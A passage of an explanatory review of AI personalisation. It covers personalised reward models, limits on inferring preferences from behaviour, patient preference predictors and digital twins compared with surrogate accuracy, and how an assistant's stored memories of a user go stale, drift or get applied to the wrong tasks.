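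P-GenRM did better on a harder test built from comparisons that other researchers had selected as especially personal. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, it reached 72.7%, while a pooled model of the same size reached 67.2%. On PRISM, the figures were 65.3% and 63.3%. Writing sixteen sets of criteria for the user and eight for similar users, then averaging the scores, raised the Chatbot Arena figure to 75.9%. Using only the eight sets for similar users gave 66.9%, about the same as the pooled model, so people similar to Ana help steady a prediction about her but are a poor substitute for her own choices.

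The two studies report sharply different scores for the older methods. Variational preference learning scored 64.3% on PRISM in Cai and colleagues' tests but 58.3% in *P-GenRM*, which used a harder selection of the data and its own implementation of the method. A lead of a few points over a rival is therefore weak evidence that a method is better, unless someone independent has tested both.

All of these tests mix personal taste with general quality, because people usually prefer a correct answer to a wrong one whatever their tastes. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They took questions from a dataset that lists what each asker wanted covered, and had a language model write one answer that met those criteria and one that avoided them, producing 2,830 pairs. On a five-point scale, human annotators rated the two kinds of answer fairly similarly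 for general quality (4.9 to 5.0 against 4.3 to 4.7) but very differently for meeting the asker's criteria (about 4.9 against 1.5).

Ma and colleagues found that the best reward model, without seeing the user's profile, picked the right answer 75.94% of the time in its best subject area. They attributed this to many of the users' criteria being things that most people would want. The rejected answers were also of slightly lower quality, which may have helped. Adding the user's raw history to the input made general reward models less accurate, because they had not been trained on such material. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level.

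A language model that was given the asker's true criteria chose the better answer in a pair 97.8% to 99.1% of the time, so nearly all the difficulty lies in learning what the person wants. The pairs were unusually easy to judge, though, because one answer in each was written to avoid the criteria.

A reward model with high accuracy on such pairs may not be good at improving a chatbot's answers. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and compared the results with the reward models' benchmark scores. The rank correlation was 0.26, and 0.37 when they trained the small model on the rewards instead. As they point out, this is an improvement on earlier benchmarks, but with only six models a correlation would have to be close to 0.9 to rule out chance. The least accurate reward model gave the second-best results in both tests.

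### What human judges think of the result

Most tests of personalisation rely on invented users, so Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used 550 real conversations from 50 people in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. They split personalisation into three stages and had paid annotators check each one.

The first stage is to extract lasting facts about a user from past conversations, much as a chatbot does to fill its memory. The share of extracted facts that annotators found doubtful or wrong was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for invented ones. About half of the doubtful facts came from overgeneralising, such as deciding that someone "is learning French" after one translation request. In other cases the model mistook details of a task for facts about the user, such as recording five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter. A small classifier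 trained on the annotators' judgements could catch most of these errors. In a trial on 250 facts, sending the flagged ones back for revision raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

The second stage is to decide which facts should affect the answer to a new request. Ana's preference for aisle seats, for example, is irrelevant to a question about Spanish tax law, but a model might mention it anyway. Each annotator judged about 20% of the facts relevant, while language models chose 40% to 60%. The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, so checking one model against another would not have revealed the error.

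In the third stage, language models wrote answers using only the facts that most annotators had called relevant. Annotators still judged 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than generic ones. Language models acting as judges gave higher marks, and several scored answers higher merely for mentioning a fact about the user. The researchers then trained reward models on the annotators' ratings, but the models' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings.

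The annotators agreed with one another at only 0.325, but a reward model could score higher than that because an average of three raters is more reliable than any one of them. By the standard formula for averaging raters, a perfect model of what the three had in common could reach roughly 0.75. The reward models fell well short of that, although they were small and had little training data. A more serious limitation is that the annotators were judging on behalf of strangers. Whether the original users liked the personalised answers is unknown, and some of the disagreement may come from annotators guessing differently about somebody else's taste.

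### When the choice was a mistake

A Bradley-Terry model assumes that a person's mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows. Researchers call such a person noisily rational. Ana took the dawn flight on eleven of her last twelve trips, so the model would estimate a strong preference for it, with a gap in value of ln 11, or about 2.4. But if she took it because she always forgets to book until the trains are full, she is making the same mistake every time, and the model would count it as a preference.

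If people chose perfectly, an observer could reduce the ambiguity about what they want by watching them in more situations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the ambiguity becomes much worse when people may err in unknown ways. They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which represents how she turns wants into actions, including her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

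At least three odd explanations fit everything Ana does. She may want nothing at all, with a planner that produces her behaviour regardless. She may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does at every moment, even when she misses a train. Or she may hate everything she does, with a planner that always picks what she likes least. All three predict the same bookings, so testing a model's predictions can't show which one is right, and in principle a model could predict every choice Ana makes and still have her preferences backwards.

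When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work for inferring what a person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Each of the odd explanations needs little more than a description of Ana's behaviour, which any explanation has to reproduce. A sensible account, in which she likes trains but books too late, is longer because it has to describe her particular wants and weaknesses. Flipping the sign of both the wants and the planner in that account gives one of about the same length in which she dislikes trains. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account is the shortest.

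Researchers have several ways to get on with the work anyway, and each one adds an assumption:

- They can assume noisy rationality, as the Bradley-Terry model does. This is often good enough for choices that people find easy, but repeated errors in one direction throw it off.
- They can model particular biases. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with tendencies such as short-sighted planning. The method corrects only for biases that somebody has thought to include.
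- They can treat apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely hard to do in practice, and object that it takes human goals to be roughly those of evolution.
- They can build in what people already assume about each other. People often agree that someone has acted against her own wishes, so they must share some standard for judging it. Armstrong and Mindermann favour this route and call such standards normative assumptions, because no amount of watching would reveal them.

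People routinely infer one another's wishes fairly well, so the theorem is a poor reason to give up on preference models. Ana's colleague would look at her travel record and guess at once that she books late, drawing on a lifetime of assumptions about forgetful people. Language models have presumably learned many of the same assumptions from human writing, which may be why a written persona can capture something that a score alone misses.

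The system can ask Ana what she wants, which usually helps. But her answer is also behaviour, and treating it as evidence of what she wants means also assuming that she is sincere and knows her own mind. Most people would accept that assumption for a question about trains. It is less safe when the question is about something she finds embarrassing or has never thought about.

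## How accurately can a prediction replace a person's own decision?

Personalised reward models pick the answer a person chose about two-thirds of the time. Doctors often have to treat patients who can't say what they want, and families have long predicted these much more serious choices with roughly the same accuracy.

### Deciding for patients who cannot

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops at home. She survives, but six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She has no advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person would want if they lost the capacity to decide. Her husband and her parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

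A surrogate, usually a close relative, has to decide for S. In many countries he isn't free to follow his own wishes and is supposed to use *substituted judgment*, which means making the decision that S would make if she could. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) defines another standard, the *best-interests standard*, as choosing whatever best promotes her overall well-being. If S had always said that she wanted doctors to try everything, substituted judgment would favour the feeding tube even if her doctors thought it wouldn't benefit her.

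*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgment into a counterfactual question, what the patient would have decided, and a normative claim, that the right choice is the one the patient would have made. Most of the research has tested only how well surrogates answer the counterfactual question.

Surrogates decide for patients who can't, so researchers test their accuracy on patients who can still answer for themselves. They ask a patient to imagine, for example, that a stroke has left her in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, and whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped. Her surrogate then predicts her answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did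 better on questions about the patient's current health (79%) than on questions about dementia (58%), according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), reports a median agreement of 71%, close to the 2006 result.

In the 2006 review, accuracy didn't improve when patients chose their own surrogates or when patients and surrogates talked beforehand. A 1994 study of 50 pairs did link earlier discussion to markedly better guesses. But according to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), the only clear effect of such talks seems to be that surrogates less often say they don't know.

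Even 68% may overstate how well surrogates know the particular patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013) asked 200 pairs whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so anyone who answered "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time. Five patients refused it, and the surrogates spotted only one of them. A statistic called kappa allows for this:

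$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how common each answer is. With *p*ₒ at 0.96 and *p*ₑ at 0.951, kappa is 0.18, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These surrogates knew what most people want but very little about how their own relative differed. Kappa was as low as −0.02 in the study's other scenarios.

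### Predicting the patient's choice by computer

If surrogates mostly predict the common answer, a simple rule should do as well. Shalowitz and colleagues (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, built one from opinion polls and other published research on what Americans want. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment only if there is at least a 1% chance that she will recover the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The rule uses no information about the individual patient, yet on the test scenarios it could handle, it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates. Surrogates are usually right 68% of the time, and they probably did better here because these scenarios were easier. Many of the scenarios gave no odds of recovery, so the researchers applied the rule based on whether the description sounded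 hopeful, which gave them some latitude.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler turned the idea into a formal proposal for a *patient preference predictor*. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), researchers would survey many people about their age, education, religion, health and values, and about the treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a patient like S is to want a feeding tube. The model would be wrong about S wherever her wishes differ from those of most people like her. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) sets out a separate objection of principle, that a decision about S's treatment should reflect her own values, which do not include her race, age or social class.

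Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, in response. Developers would further train a language model on S's own material, which might include her emails, blog posts, past treatment decisions, and answers to questionnaires or to experiments that made her trade one value against another. They could give her medical records more weight than her shopping history by training on them more times. The system would estimate which treatment S would choose, how sure she would be, and how she would want the decision made, such as how much say her family should have.

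Nobody had built or tested a P4 when Earp and colleagues proposed it, so they argued mostly by analogy with language models that had predicted people's film ratings and survey answers and imitated the styles of particular philosophers. They also thought a P4 wouldn't have to be very good, because the accuracy of surrogates "seems to hover around chance". That understates a 68% success rate on questions where the answer is usually yes or no, although the kappa values from the stroke study give it some support.

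A P4 would be hard to test on the patients it is meant for, since no one can find out what they would have chosen. The best available test, which researchers also use on surrogates, is to have it predict the answers of people who can still give them. Several teams have tested language models this way, mostly on survey questions. They call a model set up to imitate one real person a *digital twin*.

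### Testing digital twins

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults and had an AI interview each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers put each person's interview into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer the survey as that person would. Two weeks later the participants took the survey again.

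A later revision of the study reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and added new conditions. It counts how often the model picked exactly the answer that the person had given:

| Source of the prediction | Matches with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
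| Model given the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Facts such as age, race and party barely improved accuracy over predicting the most common answer. The interview helped a lot, and accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

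The last row matters because people don't always answer the same question the same way. They misread it, waver or change their minds, so a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong about what a person thinks. Researchers therefore often divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people match their own earlier answers. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported the original result this way, saying the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own. Dividing the revised figures, 72.8 by 79.5, gives 92%.

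The ratio of a model's accuracy to a person's own consistency is easy to misread, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 59.3/79.5, or 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency the model closed, which in this case is 13.5 points out of 20.2, or two thirds. Self-consistency is also not a true ceiling on accuracy. Suppose Ana says "train" nine times out of ten when asked how she would like to travel. Two of her answers will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but a model that always says "train" will be right 90% of the time. A model can therefore score above 100% on the ratio and still make mistakes. Consistency over two weeks is also weak evidence of consistency over longer periods. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life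 preferences unpredictably.

Results on unfamiliar questions have been much weaker. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic choices. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, with 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They scored accuracy by closeness, so a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scored 83%. The twins averaged 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for a model given only 14 demographic facts, 73.4% for a model given no information about the person, and 62.9% for random answers.

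A twin can score well on closeness by giving safe answers near the middle of a scale, so Peng and colleagues also measured the correlation between twins and people on each question, which shows whether people who gave high answers had twins who did too. The average correlation was 0.20, which they compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. Demographic facts alone gave 0.15. The twins' answers varied less than the people's and leaned towards stereotypes, and they were more accurate for people with more education and income. An assistant that relied on such a twin would treat Ana much as it treated any consultant of her age.

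Park's team had an easier task in one respect, because its interviews covered many of the same subjects as the survey. The researchers removed questions that overlapped too closely, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. The team also used a newer model in the revised study, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the questions. The revised study does show that a twin can do more than give generic answers. Given only demographic facts, the model agreed with a simulation of nobody in particular 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Given interviews and surveys, it agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

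Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, tested whether digital twins could be built from ordinary records, since few firms will interview each customer for two hours. They built twins of 500 members of a long-running German household panel from answers collected for other purposes, then tested them on 183 held-back questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, scored by how close predictions came to the real answers, and the best correlation was 0.59, three times what Peng and colleagues found. Much of that difference in correlation may arise because the held-back questions came from the same panel as the answers used to build the twins, and facts about someone's job, household and spending tend to go together. All three models tested did better with the raw list of past answers than with a written summary of the person.

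Most of these tests compare what a model says with what people say. Park and colleagues also tested choices with money at stake, in five economic games where participants decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger or entrust to one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for simulations given demographic facts and 0.29 for those given the full interview and survey data. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The two-hour interview therefore did not improve the predictions, and the simulations tended to choose the more profitable option more often than people did. These games differ greatly from buying Ana's train tickets, but an assistant that can predict her opinions may not be able to predict how she will spend her money.

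### Accuracy and authority

Some critics of preference predictors would object to letting a P4 decide for S even if it were right about patients like her 95% of the time, because they think respecting a person takes more than choosing the option she would have picked. On the strictest version of this view, which Earp and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Stephen John, a decision made for S should use only the reasons, values and evidence that she would have considered. That would rule out using her insurance status, which may well help predict her choice but which she would hardly have given as a reason for refusing a feeding tube.

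A P4 meets part of this objection, because it works from S's own words and choices. The critics add that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind her preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If S's brother reports what she told him she would want, doctors will accept it even if he doesn't know why she wanted it. But the brother is passing on something S said, while a P4 would answer a question she may never have considered. His report may be acceptable because it repeats what she said, in which case a prediction would lack the same standing, however accurate it was.

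The philosopher Jakob Mainz objects that people also care about how others work out their preferences. S might accept a guess from her family but hate the thought of a program reading her old social media posts. Earp and colleagues answer that people could decline to have a P4 or rule out particular sources. They also hope that a P4 could infer how S would want the decision made, but using it to establish her permission to rely on it would be circular. They leave open whether it could make such inferences and fall back on offering people the choice in advance. That is the better answer, because S would then have authorised the system herself.

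Hospitals already treat accuracy and the authority to decide as separate. Surrogates chosen by patients are no more accurate than those the law assigns by default, yet the patient has given a chosen surrogate the right to decide, and the surrogate keeps it even after a wrong guess. The 2007 rule predicted patients' choices as accurately as surrogates did but had no such right. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that better statistics alone couldn't determine who should decide, and asked whether patients care more about which decision is made or who makes it.

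The answers so far depend on whom researchers ask. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions for others. Of these, 21 liked the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. The other five wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. These are opinions, and 26 interviews are few, but they address who should have authority to decide, which the accuracy of digital twins can't settle.

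Ana's case differs from S's because Ana can answer. Earp and colleagues intend the P4 for patients who left too little evidence of their wishes, and much of the argument for it depends on there being no one to ask. An assistant that is 95% sure Ana would approve a ticket can still ask her. If it buys the ticket without her permission, her being pleased afterwards doesn't mean she authorized the purchase. Similarly, a pollster who knows exactly how she will vote can't cast her ballot. But if Ana has told the assistant to book whatever it thinks she would like, it has her permission to book a train even on a day when she would rather have flown. Accuracy then matters to whether she was wise to give that permission and whether she should keep it in place.

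Earp and colleagues also warn that families and doctors may rely on a P4 more than they should, because language models sound equally confident whether the evidence behind a statement is strong or weak. They want developers to address this before any hospital uses a P4, perhaps by having the system calculate and display its own uncertainty. Otherwise, a fluent paragraph about what S would have wanted might settle the argument between her husband and her parents, even if it was based on a few old emails.

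## What happens to a preference after an assistant stores it?

In April, a month after her knee surgery, Ana tells her assistant, "I'd rather take the train to Barcelona while my knee is healing." A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so other software has to save the remark and put it into the model's input when she next travels. This usually takes five steps:

1. *Extraction.* A model reads the chat and notes what seems worth keeping, perhaps "Ana prefers trains".
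2. *Summarising.* The software merges the note with older ones into "Ana prefers trains, aisle seats and small hotels".
3. *Storage.* It saves the result as a profile, or as one entry among thousands, ideally with a date.
4. *Retrieval.* When Ana asks for a trip, the software adds the whole profile to the model's input, or only the entries that most resemble her request.
5. *Use.* The model reads the preference alongside the request and picks the 6.30 train.

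In this example, the route and the knee disappeared at step 1. Zhang, Liu and August's annotators often found this kind of overgeneralising in notes from real chats.

The *stored copy* is the system's current record of Ana's preferences, which may differ from what she wants now. *Staleness* occurs when her preferences have changed since the record was made. For example, if her knee heals by June and she would rather fly again, the note about trains is out of date. *Record drift* occurs when the system distorts or misapplies the record although her preferences haven't changed. For example, "while my knee is healing" might become "prefers trains" and later "refuses to fly", or the assistant might apply the note to a trip to Lisbon. Correcting a stale record requires new evidence about Ana, because nothing in the April chat can show that her knee has healed, but her original words may be enough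 to correct a record that has drifted.

### ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three versions of ChatGPT's memory. The first, launched in April 2024, saved notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", so it would probably have missed Ana's remark about her knee. OpenAI compares it to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else, and says that the notes tended to become wrong or irrelevant over time.

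In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that automatically writes memories from past chats. For a year it only supplemented the saved notes, but the June 2026 version works without them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, this version replaces the list of separate facts with a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can read the highlights on a summary page, correct them, add information, and choose which topics ChatGPT should raise and when. OpenAI released this version first to paying users in the United States. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of what it was, which made it practical to include them.

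OpenAI counts several things as preferences, including instructions ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal constraints ("I'm vegetarian") and facts that affect what is relevant (living near San Francisco). The user gave the instruction about Stan explicitly, but an assistant can only infer from where they live that they want local restaurants. A prose profile can easily lose this distinction.

OpenAI has three aims for memory and tests ChatGPT on each. The Decoder and Arora (2026), in *ChatGPT can now remember better*, report the scores:

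| Aim | OpenAI's example | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry useful context forward | Suggesting equipment that fits the user's camera | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Follow preferences and constraints | Suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Stay current | Knowing that a trip to Singapore is over | 52.2% | 75.1% |

ChatGPT's saved notes from 2024 scored 41.5% on carrying context forward and 31.4% on following preferences. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, so they are better evidence of improvement between versions than of how often memory works for an ordinary user. Even on these tests, the newest version followed preferences only 71.3% of the time. If a trip for Ana depended on three preferences, and ChatGPT followed each at that rate with independent errors, it would get all three right on only 36% of trips.

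As OpenAI describes them, the tests also reward the model for using a relevant memory, but none appears to penalise using one where it doesn't belong.

OpenAI's example of keeping memory current is a user who returns home from Singapore and asks for a takeaway that is still open. With stale memory, ChatGPT answers as if it were 5.19 in the morning and recommends a 24-hour McDonald's in Singapore. With the new system, the entry "You're going to Singapore in July" has become "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and the user gets restaurants near home. A trip has an end date, so the system can tell from the date alone that the entry is out of date. This doesn't work for Ana's knee or for most preferences, which have no end date.

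### When the person changes and the record doesn't

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well assistants keep up with people whose preferences change. It uses 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences in total. Each user has a sequence of tasks, such as ordering food or booking travel, and a record of past chats, searches and purchases that averages about 2,100 events over four years. The assistant has to work out the user's preferences from that record. About a fifth of the events are misleading, such as orders a user placed for somebody else.

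On average, a user's preferences change 48 times. Three quarters of the changes add a new preference and the rest remove or alter an old one, so an assistant that only adds notes will end up acting on preferences the user no longer has. Some changes never appear in the record. For example, when a user's pregnancy ends, the preferences that came with it lapse, even though she never mentions them again.

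Chen and colleagues compared three ways of giving an assistant this history:

- The assistant reads the full record.
- In summary memory, a model rewrites a single summary each time new events arrive. Its instructions are to keep what is still valid, replace what the new events contradict, and stay within 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words.
- In retrieval memory, software cuts the record into short passages and stores them all. For each task it fetches up to eight passages that most resemble the request.

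Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, completed 50.3% of the tasks with the full record, 45.4% with summary memory and 43.0% with retrieval memory. With the full record, it succeeded in all four attempts on only 33.7% of the tasks. The other leading models also did worse with either type of memory than with the full record, while many weaker models did better with a summary, perhaps because they have trouble following a long record. Averaged over all the models, performance generally fell over a user's first ten tasks as the history grew. Chen and colleagues suggest that with memory, early errors in the record carry over into later tasks.

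Better storage would solve only part of the problem. When Chen and colleagues gave Claude models the user's true preferences, the models still completed only 51.2% of tasks on average. In many failures, the models chose popular or highly rated items over ones that suited the user.

One invented user, a 26-year-old office worker in Jinzhou, China, shows how the two memory designs handle a changing diet. In March 2027 (the benchmark uses future dates), she gives up spicy food for light Cantonese dishes. Over the summer she comes to love durian, and by December she has stopped eating pork.

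| Date | What was true | Summary memory | Retrieval memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | She had switched to light food | Recorded the switch | Fetched spicy orders from 2026 |
| September 2027 | For deliveries, she wanted shops rated 4.3 or higher | Kept the rule | Missed the rule |
| December 2027 | She no longer ate pork | Recorded the change | Fetched old orders for pork hotpot |

In September she asked for a Cantonese dessert. The assistant with retrieval memory told her it remembered the durian, then ordered from a shop rated 4.0, although a shop rated 5.0 sold the same dessert. It had searched for passages that resembled a request for dessert, so it missed the general rule about shop ratings. Similarity also doesn't show which of two passages replaced the other, so her old spicy orders kept coming back. To her, the assistant would have seemed to know her well.

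Chen and colleagues chose one user to illustrate the difference between summary memory and retrieval memory. Over her 20 tasks, summary memory scored 0.18 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while the gap for Opus 4.6 across all users was only 0.024. A fixed-length summary also has to leave out more of a person's history each year.

### Giving recent behaviour more weight

Software can also track a preference as a number and let recent behaviour count for more. In *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025) combine two averages. One covers only the last *W* observations:

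$$\mathrm{SW}_t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=t-W+1}^{t} p_i$$

The other, an exponential moving average, covers the whole history, with older observations counting for less and less:

$$\mathrm{EMA}_t = \beta\,\mathrm{EMA}_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,p_t$$

The estimate is a weighted mix of the two:

$$\hat{w}_t = \lambda\,\mathrm{SW}_t + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{EMA}_t$$

Here *p* is the latest observation, β sets how slowly the long average changes, and λ sets how much the recent average counts. Sun and colleagues apply this to the style of a chatbot's answers (tone, emotion, length, density of information and formality), but the same arithmetic could follow Ana's travel. Score each train trip 1 and each flight 0, and set *W* to 3, β to 0.8 and λ to 0.5. After a long run of trains, both averages are 1. If Ana then starts flying, they change as follows:

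| Flights since the change | Recent average | Long average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

After a single flight, which might be a one-off, the estimate still favours trains, but a second flight brings it just below half. The gap between the two averages grows from 0.13 to 0.51. Sun and colleagues adjust this gap for how much the averages normally vary and use it as a signal that the person has changed. When the adjusted gap passes a threshold, the software can rewrite the instructions it gives the model.

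The method depends on observing Ana's own choices. If the assistant buys her tickets unprompted, it will keep buying train tickets after June, because the old estimate favours trains. If the software counts those purchases as Ana's choices, both averages will stay at 1 even if she would rather fly. To avoid this, the software would have to record who made each booking and leave the assistant's bookings out of the averages.

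Sun and colleagues added their method to several existing memory systems and tested them on questions about long conversations. With a 7-billion-parameter model and the best of the memory systems, the score for questions about time rose from 17.6 to 23.2 out of 100, while scores for simple questions hardly changed. These tests measure question answering, so they provide little evidence about following preferences. More direct evidence comes from a scripted five-turn conversation in which the user first asks for jokes and then for a serious explanation of quantum computing. Human raters judged the style consistent 94% of the time with the method and 35% without it. However, the scripted user stated the change explicitly, which Ana might never do.

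### When the record changes and the person doesn't

A stored preference can drift without any new evidence about the person. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) describe one way this might happen in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*. A user says he likes mildly spicy food. A summary shortens this to "likes spicy food", a summary of that summary turns it into "loves very spicy food", and the assistant ends up recommending wings made with ghost pepper, one of the hottest chillies. Each rewrite changes the meaning only slightly, but the changes add up because each one starts from the previous version.

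Lam and colleagues made up this example and label it an illustration. They didn't measure how often summaries strengthen a preference, or whether summaries weaken it just as often. Their paper proposes a design for safer memory and suggests experiments others could run on it.

It does define a measure of drift:

$$\delta = 1 - \mathrm{sim}\big(E(M_T),\,E(K)\big)$$

*M* is the memory after *T* rewrites, *K* is an accurate record, and *E* converts a text to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between the lists for *M* and *K* is 1 when they point in the same direction. This may be a poor measure of the chilli problem, since "likes mildly spicy food" and "loves very spicy food" cover the same topic in similar words and could score as nearly identical.

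Lam and colleagues also show how to limit drift. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total after *T* rewrites is at most *T*ε. If, every *N* rewrites, the system corrects its memory against an unaltered log of the original conversations, the total stays at or below about *N*ε, plus any error the correction leaves. With ε at 0.01, the error after a hundred rewrites could reach 1.0, but only 0.1 with a check after every ten. The lower limit holds only if the check works. Both limits are worst cases, because errors in opposite directions would partly cancel.

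Stored summaries may make preferences seem stronger or more permanent than they are, because a summary has to be shorter than its source and words such as "mildly", "usually" and "while my knee is healing" are easy to cut. Two published examples fit this pattern. In *VitaBench 2.0*, the Jinzhou user truly preferred light flavours and delivery shops rated at least 4.3. By September her summary described "absolute light flavour" and called the rating a "hard gate". Chen and colleagues counted both entries as correct. In OpenAI's Singapore example, the user prefers hotels with strong air conditioning, and ChatGPT's reply describes this as an unusually strict hard gate. Both users may have spoken that strongly in earlier chats, so these examples are reasons to test for the error but don't establish that it occurs.

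OpenAI says dreaming draws on a user's chat history. If each pass starts from the original chats, this kind of drift should stay small. If it starts mainly from the previous summary, errors could accumulate, as Lam and colleagues fear.

### When a true preference gets into the wrong task

A preference can be current and accurately worded and still do damage if the assistant applies it where it doesn't belong. Suppose Ana's profile notes that she hates waiting and skims the ends of novels. She asks the assistant to merge two client databases, using a tool that offers a "quick" or "comprehensive" check of the data. Her reading habits have no bearing on which check the assistant should choose.

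Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built 105 scenarios for *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. Each pairs a professional task with five or six memories from the user's private life that reflect one of five traits: impatience, thrift, a preference for simplicity, comfort with risk, or self-reliance. The tasks come from seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. The memories don't mention the task, and Dabas and colleagues checked by hand that they were irrelevant to it.

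They ran each scenario five times each with no memories, with neutral memories about ordinary life, and with the biased memories. For each run they measured the share of settings that mattered that had switched from the value the model chose without memories to a worse one. Across eight models, this share averaged between 0.38 and 0.83 with biased memories and between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral ones. The neutral memories matched the biased ones in length, format and detail, so the difference comes from the traits, not the extra text. The models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were not the newest by October 2026.

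Dabas and colleagues designed the scenarios to be worst cases. A language model wrote each one, tested it on GPT-5.2, and revised it over four attempts to make the effect as strong as possible, and the researchers kept the attempt that scored highest. The results therefore show that current models are susceptible, but not how often this happens to real users. Most of the other models drifted more than GPT-5.2, so the scenarios weren't exploiting a quirk of that model.

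The generator also had access to the task when it wrote the memories, so their wording might have hinted at the answer. To test this, Dabas and colleagues gave each scenario a set of memories written for a different scenario. These memories reflected the same trait but shared no key words with the new task. The excess drift over neutral memories fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4. So shared wording explained more than half of the effect in GPT-5.4 but little of it in Gemini.

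The effect also persisted when three widely used memory programs stored and fetched the memories. These programs often saved a memory as a general rule without its personal context, much as step 1 turned Ana's remark about her knee into "prefers trains". The model then could not tell that the rule came from a different context.

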